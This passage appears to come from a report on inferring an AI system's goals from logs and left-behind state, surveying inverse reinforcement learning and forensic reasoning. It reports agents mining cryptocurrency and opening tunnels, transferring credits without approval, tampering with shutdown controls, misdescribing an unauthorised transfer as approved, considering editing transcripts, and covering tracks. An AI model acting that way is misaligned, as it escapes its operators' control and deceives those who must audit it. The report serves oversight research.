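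ROME was being trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Its programming tasks came with tests, and it did not need to mine or open a tunnel to pass them. There are at least three plausible explanations for why it did so.

ROME may have been gathering resources for later use, as the team's phrase "instrumental side effects" partly suggests. But each task ran in its own sandbox, so ROME would probably have lost access to any coins it mined unless it stored the wallet's key outside the sandbox. The tunnel could have let it do that, so it matters whether the tunnel and the mining occurred in the same episodes.

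Alternatively, ROME may have been reproducing commands from its training data, which included system-administration sessions from developer forums, where tunnelling commands are common, and may well have included mining scripts too. If a stray command occurred in an episode that also passed its tests, training could have reinforced the command along with the useful work.

Third, ROME may have been following an instruction that someone had planted in its working files. The team built tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, one of which could have contained a malicious package. The logs make a conventional intruder unlikely, but ROME could have started the steps itself in response to a planted instruction.

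These explanations predict different evidence:

| Evidence | Gathering resources | Copying a script | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet receiving the coins | ROME can reach its key later | Address from public code, or a made-up one | The attacker's wallet |
| Other end of the tunnel | A machine or relay service that ROME can use again | Address from an example | The attacker's machine |
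| Tasks where it happens | Many unrelated tasks | Tasks that resemble the script's usual setting | Tasks containing the same package or text |
| After someone blocks mining | ROME looks for other resources | ROME repeats the command or gives up | ROME follows any further instructions in the file |
| Spending | ROME buys something useful for its goal | None | Only the attacker spends |

*Let It Flow* reports no wallet address or sum of money, and it does not identify who owned the machine at the other end of the tunnel. Copying seems at least as likely as gathering resources, mainly because an agent confined to one sandbox per task would have had trouble spending anything.

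In response, the team built training tasks that steer the agent towards similar unsafe actions, such as changing protected system files during a code-editing job, and paired them with examples of safe behaviour. Retraining is a sensible precaution, but if the mining then stops, the investigator can no longer study what triggered it unless the team has kept the earlier version of the model.

### Shortcuts in seven office tasks

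In a controlled experiment, researchers can vary how useful a resource is and see whether agents still take it. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko did this in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), using seven tasks that each have an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can scale the service down and request an extension, or it can move another team's credits without the finance department's approval.

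In the other tasks, the agent can:

- move tokens into a restricted reserve so that an audit passes
- submit a GPU job from a privileged account outside its assignment
- override maintenance controls to finish a software deployment
- disable cost controls to save a training run
- tamper with shutdown controls to keep its machine running
- leave hidden notes for its own later sessions

Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 attempts. They took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of the 86, taking it in 17.3% and 16.7% of their attempts. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of theirs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. The tasks involving the cloud budget, the maintenance controls and the machine due for shutdown produced 73 of the 86 cases.

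The variants give some indication of why the models did it. Each row below covers 210 attempts. The study gives the counts for the first two rows, and the other counts follow from its published differences and total.

| Variant | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
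| Policy vague | 14 |
| Agent under observation | 6 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |

The two variants with a permitted shortcut are the most useful for inferring a goal. An agent that valued credits or a longer-running machine for their own sake would have a reason to take the shortcut even when it didn't help with the task. The models almost never did, so they seem to have taken the shortcuts mostly for instrumental reasons. But the comparison pools all seven tasks, and only some of the shortcuts involve acquiring resources.

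The details of individual attempts also fit a bounded goal. An audit in *Instrumental Choices* confirmed a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or a similar document before acting. In one blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 scaled the service down, found that it was still 500 credits short, and transferred exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. The timing and amount of GLM-5.1's transfer are what one would expect from an agent trying to finish its task, although an agent that wanted more credits might also have stopped at 500 to avoid notice.

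The invented 5% for the bounded task depends heavily on the circumstances. The models took shortcuts in 1.9% of baseline attempts and 17.6% of attempts with the official route blocked. If an open-ended goal made acquisition 90% likely, the likelihood ratio favoring it over a bounded task would be about 47 with the first rate and 5 with the second. This comparison is rough because the rates are averages over very different models and tasks. But an investigator should find out whether the agent had a legitimate way to finish its work before she treats resource acquisition as evidence of an open-ended goal.

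She should also check whether the agent's account matches what it took. In one attempt, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, and warn that their benchmark records behaviour, not hidden goals. The tasks were short and had no lasting consequences outside the sandbox.

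In a follow-up with the Gemini models, the researchers repeated the blocked variant of the three tasks with the most shortcuts. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. If the models had strongly wanted the resources themselves, these changes would probably not have had such a large effect, though 18 attempts are too few to say much about either model.

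## Separating intended effects from side effects

The researchers who audited GLM-5.1's budget transfer had a record of every step the model took. But often an investigator has only the result, such as a disk with some files missing or a server with an account nobody recognises. She can still learn something about the system's goal by working out what it must have done to produce that result, and what it could have done instead.

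### Reasoning backwards from a state

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed a method for this called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). They had in mind a household robot that arrives in a home where somebody already lives and can learn what that person wants from how she has left things. An investigator would use the same calculation to infer an AI system's goals from what it has left behind.

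She takes a candidate reward function R and considers every past sequence of states and actions that could have ended in the state she found. The probability of that state under R is the sum of the probabilities of those sequences:

P(observed state | R) = Σ P(sequence | R)

The probability of one sequence is a product over its steps:

P(sequence | R) = P(starting state) × Π [P(action | state, R) × P(next state | state, action)]

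The first factor in the brackets is the agent's policy, which Shah and colleagues derive from R by assuming the agent is noisily rational. The second describes how the environment responds to each action. The investigator repeats the calculation for other candidates for R, and the ratio of any two results is a likelihood ratio. If she had seen the actions, she could use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and skip the sum.

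### The room with a vase

Alice has crossed a room to reach a door, and a vase stands on the direct path. She could have walked straight through it, gone round over a carpet or gone round over bare floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either detour costs her 1, that β is 1, and that breaking the vase is worth −3 to someone who dislikes broken vases and +3 to someone who enjoys breaking them. (The room in the original study is a grid with many more possible paths.)

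| Candidate reward function | Straight through | Round by carpet | Round by floor | Vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about vases | 58% | 21% | 21% | 42% |
| Dislikes broken vases | 6% | 47% | 47% | 94% |
| Enjoys breaking vases | 96% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The last column adds the probabilities of the two detours, because both leave the same state behind. An intact vase is about 2.2 times as probable if Alice dislikes broken vases as if she doesn't care, so one crossing gives only weak evidence. If she crossed the room ten times, chose her route afresh each time, and never broke the vase, the ratio would be raised to the tenth power, giving roughly 2,800.

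The vase's survival is much weaker evidence about Alice's preference for carpets. If Alice didn't care about vases but valued the carpet route at 1 more than the bare floor, the vase would survive 58% of the time instead of 42%, a ratio of only 1.4. In the experiment, RLSP inferred a slight preference for carpets because most paths to Alice's door crossed one.

### What the methods recovered

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds where a robot had incomplete instructions, or none, and had to infer the rest from the state of the room. When told only to go to a door, the robot avoided the vase. It also avoided stepping on a moving toy train, and correctly inferred that Alice didn't care where on the track the train was. It inferred from two apples in a basket that she wanted apples picked, and went on picking them.

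In another room, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the missing battery. An investigator could make the same mistake by assuming that a system wanted to get rid of something it used up.

Summing over every possible past is feasible only in very small environments. Lindner, Shah and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to run a simulation backwards from the observed state, sampling plausible earlier actions and states (*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, 2021). They tested the method on simulated robots, giving it 1, 10 or 50 states from a robot that had already learned a skill.

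Their method learned to balance a cheetah-like robot on its front leg from a single state, though the robot sometimes fell over. The state included joint speeds, so it held more information than a photograph would. Jumping was harder, with one state producing erratic hops and 50 states needed to match the original jump closely. On an upright pendulum, the method averaged 303 points out of 1,000 from one state, but the reported spread fits one near-success and two almost total failures.

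A much simpler method, which rewards the robot for resembling the observed state and ignores how it got there, sometimes did better. Given one observed state of a robot running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for the full method, which simulates the past. But it failed on the pendulum and at balancing and jumping. Simulating the past seems worthwhile mainly when the observed state doesn't make the goal obvious.

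### The starting state, the elapsed time and the dynamics

These results depend on assumptions that an investigator would have to check. One is the starting state, which determines what the agent had a chance to affect. In one of the rooms that Shah and colleagues built, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's known starting point and her door. RLSP rightly inferred almost nothing from the vase's survival, so the robot, which had a different route, broke it. When the researchers changed RLSP's assumptions so that Alice could have started anywhere, its calculation included journeys that passed the vase, and it inferred that she cared about it. The robot then behaved better, but the inference relied on journeys Alice hadn't made.

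Elapsed time also matters. Two apples picked in ten steps suggest that Alice wanted apples, while two in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cared. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what she was avoiding. Lindner and colleagues could simulate only about ten steps back, because errors accumulated and made results worse over longer periods.

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, removed the assumption of a fixed time. Their method considers pasts of any length and allows for the agent being interrupted partway. From one picture of a figure standing beside a green key, it infers that the figure wants a blue gem behind a locked door, so it can recognise the key as a means to the gem. Its inferences correlated strongly with those of 200 people, but human intuition may be wrong about an AI system. The method also still needs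 a list of possible goals. Chandra and colleagues suggest forensic reconstruction as a possible use.

An investigator who doesn't know an environment's dynamics can't separate what the agent changed from what would have changed anyway. RLSP had the complete rules of its grid worlds, and its successor had a simulator. Computers are fairly convenient to investigate because a backup can supply the starting state and timestamps can supply the elapsed time. The investigator can then restore the backup and run the machine without the agent to see what changes. But RLSP and its successor both assume that one agent produced the state, whereas a company's server has many users and programs.

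RLSP also needed a list of the features that Alice might care about, such as broken vases and apples in baskets. It can't infer a preference about anything missing from that list, which is a serious limitation when the goal is unknown.

### Aim, means and by-product

An investigator who knows that a system caused an effect may not know whether the effect was the system's aim, a means to that aim, or a by-product that served no purpose. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that separates by-products from the other two. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed under it.

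In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so destroying the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would burn and a court might hold him responsible.

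Effects that a system brings about as a means to its goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee might acquire beans and resist being switched off. If someone guaranteed it the beans, it would not work to acquire them. To distinguish a means from the goal it serves, the investigator can guarantee the goal instead. If the coffee were certain to arrive, the robot would have no use for the beans.

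An investigator can test whether an agent intended an effect without access to the agent's beliefs or reward function. She guarantees the effect and checks whether the agent still acts as it did. Ward and colleagues apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level, so getting the coin hadn't been a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

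They prove that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and preferences under two conditions. The agent must choose the best policy however the environment changes, and it must depart from the alternative only when doing so is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best. For example, an agent that deletes files from habit, and loses nothing by it, may keep deleting them after the reason is gone.

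The wording of the guarantee can also change the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more plausibly drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about, or led it to give more weight to harmlessness, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach him how to make the explosive.

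*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) scores an agent from 0 to 1 on an outcome, based on where the outcome's probability under the agent's policy falls between the lowest and highest probabilities the agent could have achieved. If an agent could have made an outcome anything from 5% to 95% likely and made it 86% likely, it scores 0.9. But Bob would score close to 1 for destroying the car, so a high score can't replace the guarantee test.

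### Why did the log disappear?

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a slow database overnight. In the morning the database is fast, and the log of the agent's commands is gone. The agent may have deleted the log deliberately, to tidy up, free disk space or hide what it did. Or the deletion may have been a side effect of reinstalling the database software, which replaced the folder containing the log.

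The investigator can start from a copy of the machine as it was that evening, guarantee one outcome at a time, and see whether the agent still takes the action that removed the log.

| What she guarantees | Tidying up | Freeing space | Concealment | By-product of reinstalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another program will delete the log | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues |
| The disk has plenty of free space | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
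| Another program files logs neatly on the same disk | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Nobody can read the log | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |

The first row separates the by-product from the three purposes, and the others separate the purposes from each other. "Continues" doesn't completely rule out a purpose, because the agent may have had several. If its purposes were both free space and concealment, it would still delete the log on an empty disk. Ward and colleagues therefore guarantee several outcomes together and look for the smallest set that removes the reason to act. Four possible purposes give 15 combinations to try, and ten give 1,023.

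The agent also has to believe the guarantee. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that looked into altering or deleting their own transcripts to get a good score, because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would check the transcripts. If an investigator had ensured that no scorer read them but hadn't told the agents, the agents' behaviour would not have changed, and the investigator might have wrongly ruled out concealment. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the related point that we can infer a dog's beliefs about unattended food from its actions because we know it wants food, but with a language model we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals.

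If she can't rerun the agent, she has to examine the state it left. Say the log took up 3 megabytes and the agent left 40 gigabytes of temporary files untouched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has already ruled out a reinstallation and started with a 90% probability that the agent was tidying up, 9% that it needed space and 1% that it was hiding something. If the chance of seeing this evidence is 10%, 1% and 60% under those three explanations, their probabilities become about 93%, 1% and 6%. Freeing space is now very unlikely, but tidying up is still by far the most likely explanation.

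The high starting probability for tidying up is a judgement with some support. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) attributes 100 of its cases, or 22.9%, to harmless requests for a "clean" or "tidy" result that led computer-using agents to delete or reset things destructively. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files, and 39% involved deletion. Both collections include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often an ordinary agent deletes a log.

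According to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026), OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites used temporary email inboxes, one of them set to delete itself after 48 hours. The security firm Asymmetric Security analysed the activity and couldn't determine whether the cover-up was deliberate. If the email service deletes every inbox after 48 hours, an agent that only needed an address to register somewhere would have left the same trace.

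### When a system disturbs very little

An agent may finish its work and leave almost everything else unchanged. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a goal that people can reach by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, they have probably been avoiding it on purpose. The more tempting the carpet route was, the stronger this evidence is. An intact vase is weak evidence of deliberate avoidance if the agent had no reason to go near it.

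Restraint also does not show that the system values what it left intact. Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with a robot that received a penalty for changing its surroundings. That robot avoided the vase even though it had no preference about vases themselves. In the room with the toy train, it immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. This minimized change by the robot's measure, but an investigator who measured something else, such as damage, would have concluded that the robot was careless.

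Small side effects are poor evidence about the main goal. A careful engineer and an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed both have reason to disturb as little as possible. If each would leave a server nearly undisturbed 80% of the time, and a careless agent would do so 10% of the time, then finding it nearly undisturbed favours either of them over the careless agent by 8 to 1. It doesn't help distinguish the engineer from the intruder.

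### Large effects without a purpose

The biggest change a system made may be a side effect, because a system has no reason to limit its effects on things it is indifferent to. Those effects can be enormous if the things use resources the system needs.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make a database fast, and a 100-gigabyte disk holds 40 gigabytes of cache (data kept ready for quick access) and 60 gigabytes of old records. The value of speed is the natural logarithm of the cache size in gigabytes. Each extra gigabyte of cache helps less than the one before but still helps, so the agent deletes all 60 gigabytes of records to make room for more cache. If it also valued each gigabyte of records at just 0.0125, it would stop at 80 gigabytes of cache, where another gigabyte adds about 1/80, or 0.0125, and keep 20 gigabytes of records.

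*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who cares about several features of a world with limited resources, and an agent whose reward function covers only some of them. It proves that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed incomplete reward function eventually makes the person worse off without limit, even if the agent isn't trying to reduce the features it sacrifices.

Coding agents already cause damage out of proportion to their tasks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 48 incidents of financial loss, most of them caused by agents setting up more computing resources than the work needed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes cases in which agents wiped whole drives, and 42% of its reports involve harm outside the agent's project. An investigator who treated the size of such losses as evidence of purpose could mistake a misdirected command for sabotage.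 For much the same reason, Stuxnet's selectivity was better evidence of its purpose than its spread was.

A large side effect can still be evidence that an agent lacks certain goals. If an agent destroyed a folder of family photographs when it could have spared them without making its task any harder, it probably gave them little or no value. This inference holds only if the agent knew what its command would do, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that agents can't reliably recognise how their commands affect files. Before concluding that the agent didn't care about the photographs, the investigator should check whether it had ever listed the folder's contents.

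## Inferring a reward function from actions

An investigator with a full log of an agent's actions can apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to them directly, without first reconstructing them from traces. IRL works best on problems like driving routes and maze games, where the choices are easy to list. Computer logs rarely record choices this clearly, and converting them into a form IRL can use takes a good deal of work and judgement.

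### Turning logs into choices

For each step, an IRL method needs the state the agent was in, the action it took and the other actions it could have taken. It also needs a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Without this model, the method can't calculate what the agent would have gained or lost by acting differently. An analyst also has to choose the features, the aspects of a state or action that the reward function can depend on.

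A power trace alone supplies none of these. It records only one number over time, so a rise from 400 to 600 watts doesn't show what the agent did or what else it could have done. Flow records are slightly more useful because an investigator could treat each connection as an action, but they don't show what was on the machine at the time or which connections the agent decided against.

The easiest case is a language model writing text, as Sun and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the end. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model chooses "is", the next state must be "The color of the sky is". Only the reward function is unknown. Inferring the reward is harder when the model uses tools, because the result of a command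 depends on the machine that receives it.

Shinde and Doshi (2025), in *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from something much messier. They used audit logs, in which an operating system records events such as a program opening a file. The logs came from exercises run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which people played the part of skilled attackers. Shinde and Doshi converted them in four steps:

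1. They built a graph that links programs, files and network connections whenever one of them acted on another.
2. From a known sign of the attack, such as a malicious file, they followed the links back to the point of entry, then forwards to everything that came from it.
3. They marked any program that had received data from the attacker's connection as untrusted, along with the files it wrote and the programs it started.
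4. They searched the graph for patterns that represent actions in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. For example, an untrusted program creating a file counts as downloading a tool.

In the largest case, 469,094 links became 17 actions. Each action had to be one of eight types, and the state consisted of four facts, such as whether the attacker had full control of the machine and whether any evidence remained.

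The preferences they inferred depend heavily on these choices. Their reward function had six features, including impact, evasion and duration. Evasion is essentially the weight on deleting evidence, so an attacker who deletes evidence scores highly on it almost by definition. In one attack, the intruder got in, downloaded a payload and left. IRL assigned negative weights to impact and evasion because the intruder hadn't gained higher privileges or erased the payload. An intruder who wanted to do both but didn't know how would have left the same record.

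Nobody knew the attackers' real preferences, so Shinde and Doshi compared their results with descriptions of the same attacks and checked whether two IRL methods ranked the six features similarly. The rankings mostly agreed, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.94. But both methods used the same list of actions and the same features, so any mistake in the conversion would affect both.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

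Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent always acts optimally, and described every reward function for which that would be true. If rewards depend only on the state, the agent's choice in state s has to satisfy this condition for every alternative action:

Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, alternative) × V(s′)

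Here V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from the next state s′ if it keeps following the same policy, with later rewards counting for less. Each side averages V over the possible next states, weighted by their probability. No alternative action may lead to a better expected future than the chosen one. This condition follows directly from the definition of an optimal policy, as Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

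Ng and Russell turned the question of what an agent wants into a set of inequalities that a computer can solve. But a reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all of them, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the agent's choices beat the next-best ones by the largest margin.

The bigger difficulty for an investigator is the assumption that the agent never makes mistakes. Suppose an agent releases an idle processor on 29 nights and keeps it on the thirtieth, though the state is exactly the same. If both choices were optimal, they must have been equally good, so the investigator has to conclude that the agent had no preference, despite the 29 nights when it released the processor.

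### Allowing for mistakes

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made mistakes unlikely instead of impossible. They consider whole paths, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. The reward of a path is a weighted sum of its features, and better paths are more probable:

probability of a path ∝ exp(θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + …)

A path whose total reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The method adjusts the weights θ until its predicted paths have the same average amount of each feature as the paths the agent took. Many probability distributions meet this condition. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the condition allows and so avoids adding preferences without evidence.

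They tried it on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using about 100,000 miles of GPS data and a map with more than 300,000 road segments. They had to fit the GPS points to roads and split the data into about 13,000 trips, and they discarded roughly 30% of those as too short, too circular or too noisy. Each path had 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.

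The drivers' true reward function was unknown, so the test was whether the method could predict their routes on 7,403 new trips, given the start and destination. Its predictions matched 78.8% of the distance driven. Predictions that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72.4%, so a sensible guess about the goal accounted for most of the accuracy, and IRL added 6.4 percentage points. An investigator studying an unfamiliar AI system may not have as good a starting guess.

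### Keeping several goals in play

Maximum-entropy IRL produces one set of weights. An investigator would often prefer a list of possible goals with a probability for each, which is what Bayesian IRL provides. Ramachandran and Amir introduced it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2007, a year before the taxi study. For a candidate reward function R, the rule is:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π [exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))]

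Q(s, a) is the total future reward, according to R, if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The fraction is the noisy-rationality formula, which compares the action taken with all the actions available in that state. Π multiplies the fractions for all the observed steps, and P(R) is how probable the investigator thought R was beforehand. The method takes a lot of computation because finding Q means solving a planning problem for every candidate reward function. Shinde and Doshi used a version that finds only the most probable one.

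Ziebart and colleagues point out that calculating probabilities one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same stretch of road, the first decision has only two options, so the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Their own method gives each route a third. With the action-by-action calculation, the goal an analyst infers from computer logs can therefore depend on whether she counts "download and run a tool" as one action or two.

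Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to specific goals, such as reaching a particular place. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 to explain how people recognise what others are trying to do:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

A planner computes the first factor on the right by working out how a noisily rational agent would pursue each goal in that environment. Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze and asked which of several marked points it was heading for. A version of the model that allowed the goal to change partway matched people's answers better than one with a fixed goal. Allowing for such changes is useful to an investigator because an agent may switch tasks partway through a log.

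The investigator still has to supply the list of goals, and the planning can take a lot of computing. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems by leaving goals out. They ask a language model to write short programs that would produce the observed behaviour, such as "patrol the border until you find another agent, then chase it", and then use Bayes' rule to weight each program. In one of their two test environments, they had written the ten programs that controlled the agents, so they knew the right answers. Their method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

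Programs like these can describe an agent that isn't pursuing anything. This could matter in a case like ROME's, where the agent may only have been reproducing a script. An inverse planner given a list of ten goals would still divide all the probability among those ten.

### Four forks and an unknown β

All the Bayesian methods need a value for β, the agent's assumed reliability. A small example shows how much depends on it. Suppose an agent has to choose four times between renting a faster machine and waiting for a slower one, and rents each time. The investigator is considering two goals. If the agent wants to finish as soon as possible, renting is worth 1.0 more than waiting. If it only wants to finish by tomorrow, renting is worth 0.2 more. With two options, the noisy-rationality formula becomes:

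probability of renting = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in value))

With β = 2, the agent would rent 88% of the time under the first goal and 60% under the second. Each choice to rent therefore favours the first goal by a factor of about 1.47, and four such choices favour it by 1.47⁴, or about 4.7. Other values of β give quite different factors.

| β | Chance of renting, first goal | Chance of renting, second goal | Four choices favour the first goal by |
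|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 52% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 60% | 4.7 to 1 |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 88% | 1.7 to 1 |

If the investigator started with even odds, she would now give the first goal a probability of 82% with β = 2, but only 66% with β = 0.5. To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would need to see 8 such choices with β = 2 and 18 with β = 0.5, assuming the agent makes each choice independently.

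Assuming that the agent is more rational doesn't always make the evidence stronger. With β = 10, the agent reliably picks even a slightly better option, so it would probably rent under either goal. The ratio is highest at about 4.9, when β is roughly 2.5, so the investigator can establish that these four choices aren't strong evidence without knowing β. Whenever she can, she should repeat the calculation with several values of β and report the range of results.

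She might also try to estimate β from the agent's behaviour, but doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every reward, so she also needs a way to fix the scale of the rewards. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fixes it by dividing a set total among three weights. The weights represent how much a speaker cares about being informative, being kind, and being seen to strike a certain balance between the two. The researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what someone would say about, for example, a friend's cake that deserved between one and five stars. The models chose from eight answers, and the researchers inferred β and the weights together from those choices.

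Nobody knows the true weights a commercial model gives to different motives, so Murthy and colleagues checked the method by telling the models to be informative, kind, or both. The inferred weights moved in the expected directions. The fitted values also predicted held-out answers with about half the error of randomly chosen values, a fairly weak baseline. The method could only find mixtures of three motives specified in advance.

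### Reconstructing a training objective

Researchers can test whether IRL recovers an AI system's real objective only if they already know that objective. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward function. They then tried to reconstruct that reward function from what the models wrote.

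The researchers paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, and fitted a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The function was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model computes internally when it processes text. On test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward functions distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

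These figures measure how well the recovered function detects toxicity, not how closely it matches the original reward. The larger model's recovered function was slightly better at detecting toxicity than the original, so it can't have been an exact copy. A more direct test was to retrain models with the recovered function, which reduced toxic output about as much as the original reward did. The smaller model's share of toxic output fell from 5.6% before either kind of training to 4.2% with the original reward and 4.1% with the recovered one. The larger model's share fell from 6.8% to 6.1% with either.

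The researchers had already decided that the inferred goal would be about toxicity, and had chosen examples that differed in toxicity. This limited what they could find, even though the weights could take any values and so allowed infinitely many candidate goals. If the training had also rewarded flattery, this comparison might never have revealed it.

Even within this narrow set, the inferred reward function wasn't unique. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's reward function, one after each round of fitting. They compared eight that performed similarly well and found that some mainly rewarded harmless text while others mainly penalised toxic text. They regard this as a strength because a developer can choose whichever version suits the job, but it doesn't help an investigator find out which one the model was trained on.

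### Reward functions as readable code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the reward function as a Python program. An investigator could read and check this program line by line, whereas a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers is hard to interpret. The language model receives examples of successful behaviour and of other behaviour, and writes several programs that should score the successful examples higher. A search keeps the programs that do this best, and the language model revises them using the cases they got wrong.

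GRACE was tested on 20 levels of BabyAI, a maze game with tasks such as going to a red ball or opening two doors. The true goal of each level was known, and a program that plays the game optimally supplied the successful runs. The language model could write any program as a candidate reward function instead of choosing from a fixed list. With only eight successful runs per level, the recovered reward functions scored every successful state in the test data above every unsuccessful one.

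That is an impressive result from so few examples, but the set-up made the task much easier. A BabyAI run ends when the agent succeeds, and Sapora and colleagues used only the final state of each successful run as a positive example. Every positive example therefore showed the language model what the world looks like when the goal has been achieved. An investigator watching an unfamiliar agent doesn't know which moments count as success, or whether the agent has succeeded yet.

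Even when a recovered reward scored perfectly on recorded examples, it didn't always produce the same behaviour as the true reward. Across many tasks at once, agents trained on GRACE's rewards succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. But on a new level that involved opening a matching door, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79%. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that GRACE got the goal wrong, because Sapora and colleagues found on other levels that a correct reward function can still be hard to learn from if it gives the agent too little guidance along the way.

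They also applied the method to recordings of people using Android phones for three tasks in the Clock app: setting a timer, starting a stopwatch and pausing it. The tasks were labelled, so the true goals were again known. GRACE again scored perfectly, but there were only 28 successful recordings, about six of which were held out for testing. The unsuccessful examples came from other apps, such as Calculator and Calendar, so a program that did little more than recognise the Clock app would have separated most of them from the successful ones. Sapora and colleagues warn that the method struggles when a state contains a lot of raw data, as an image does. The full state of a company's server would contain far more data than that of a maze or a phone screen.

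### Inferring a goal from an agent's path

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) trained neural networks to predict an agent's destination on a map. The best network was right 36% of the time after seeing half the path and 56% after seeing all of it. The 56% is surprisingly low because the full path includes the destination, but the network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the last one. A Bayesian calculation using the noisy-rationality formula reached about 93% on complete paths, but it used the true model of how the agents moved. An investigator rarely has such a model for an unfamiliar AI agent, so her situation is closer to the neural network's.

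The other study, *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), gave language models a list of possible goals in a block-stacking puzzle and asked which one an agent was pursuing. In one example, a model cut a list of 21 goals down to eight after the first moves but chose the wrong one. In another, it reasonably gave every goal the same score because it had too little evidence to tell them apart. It did better once most of a stack had been built. The list always included the right answer, as in the other tests that used one.

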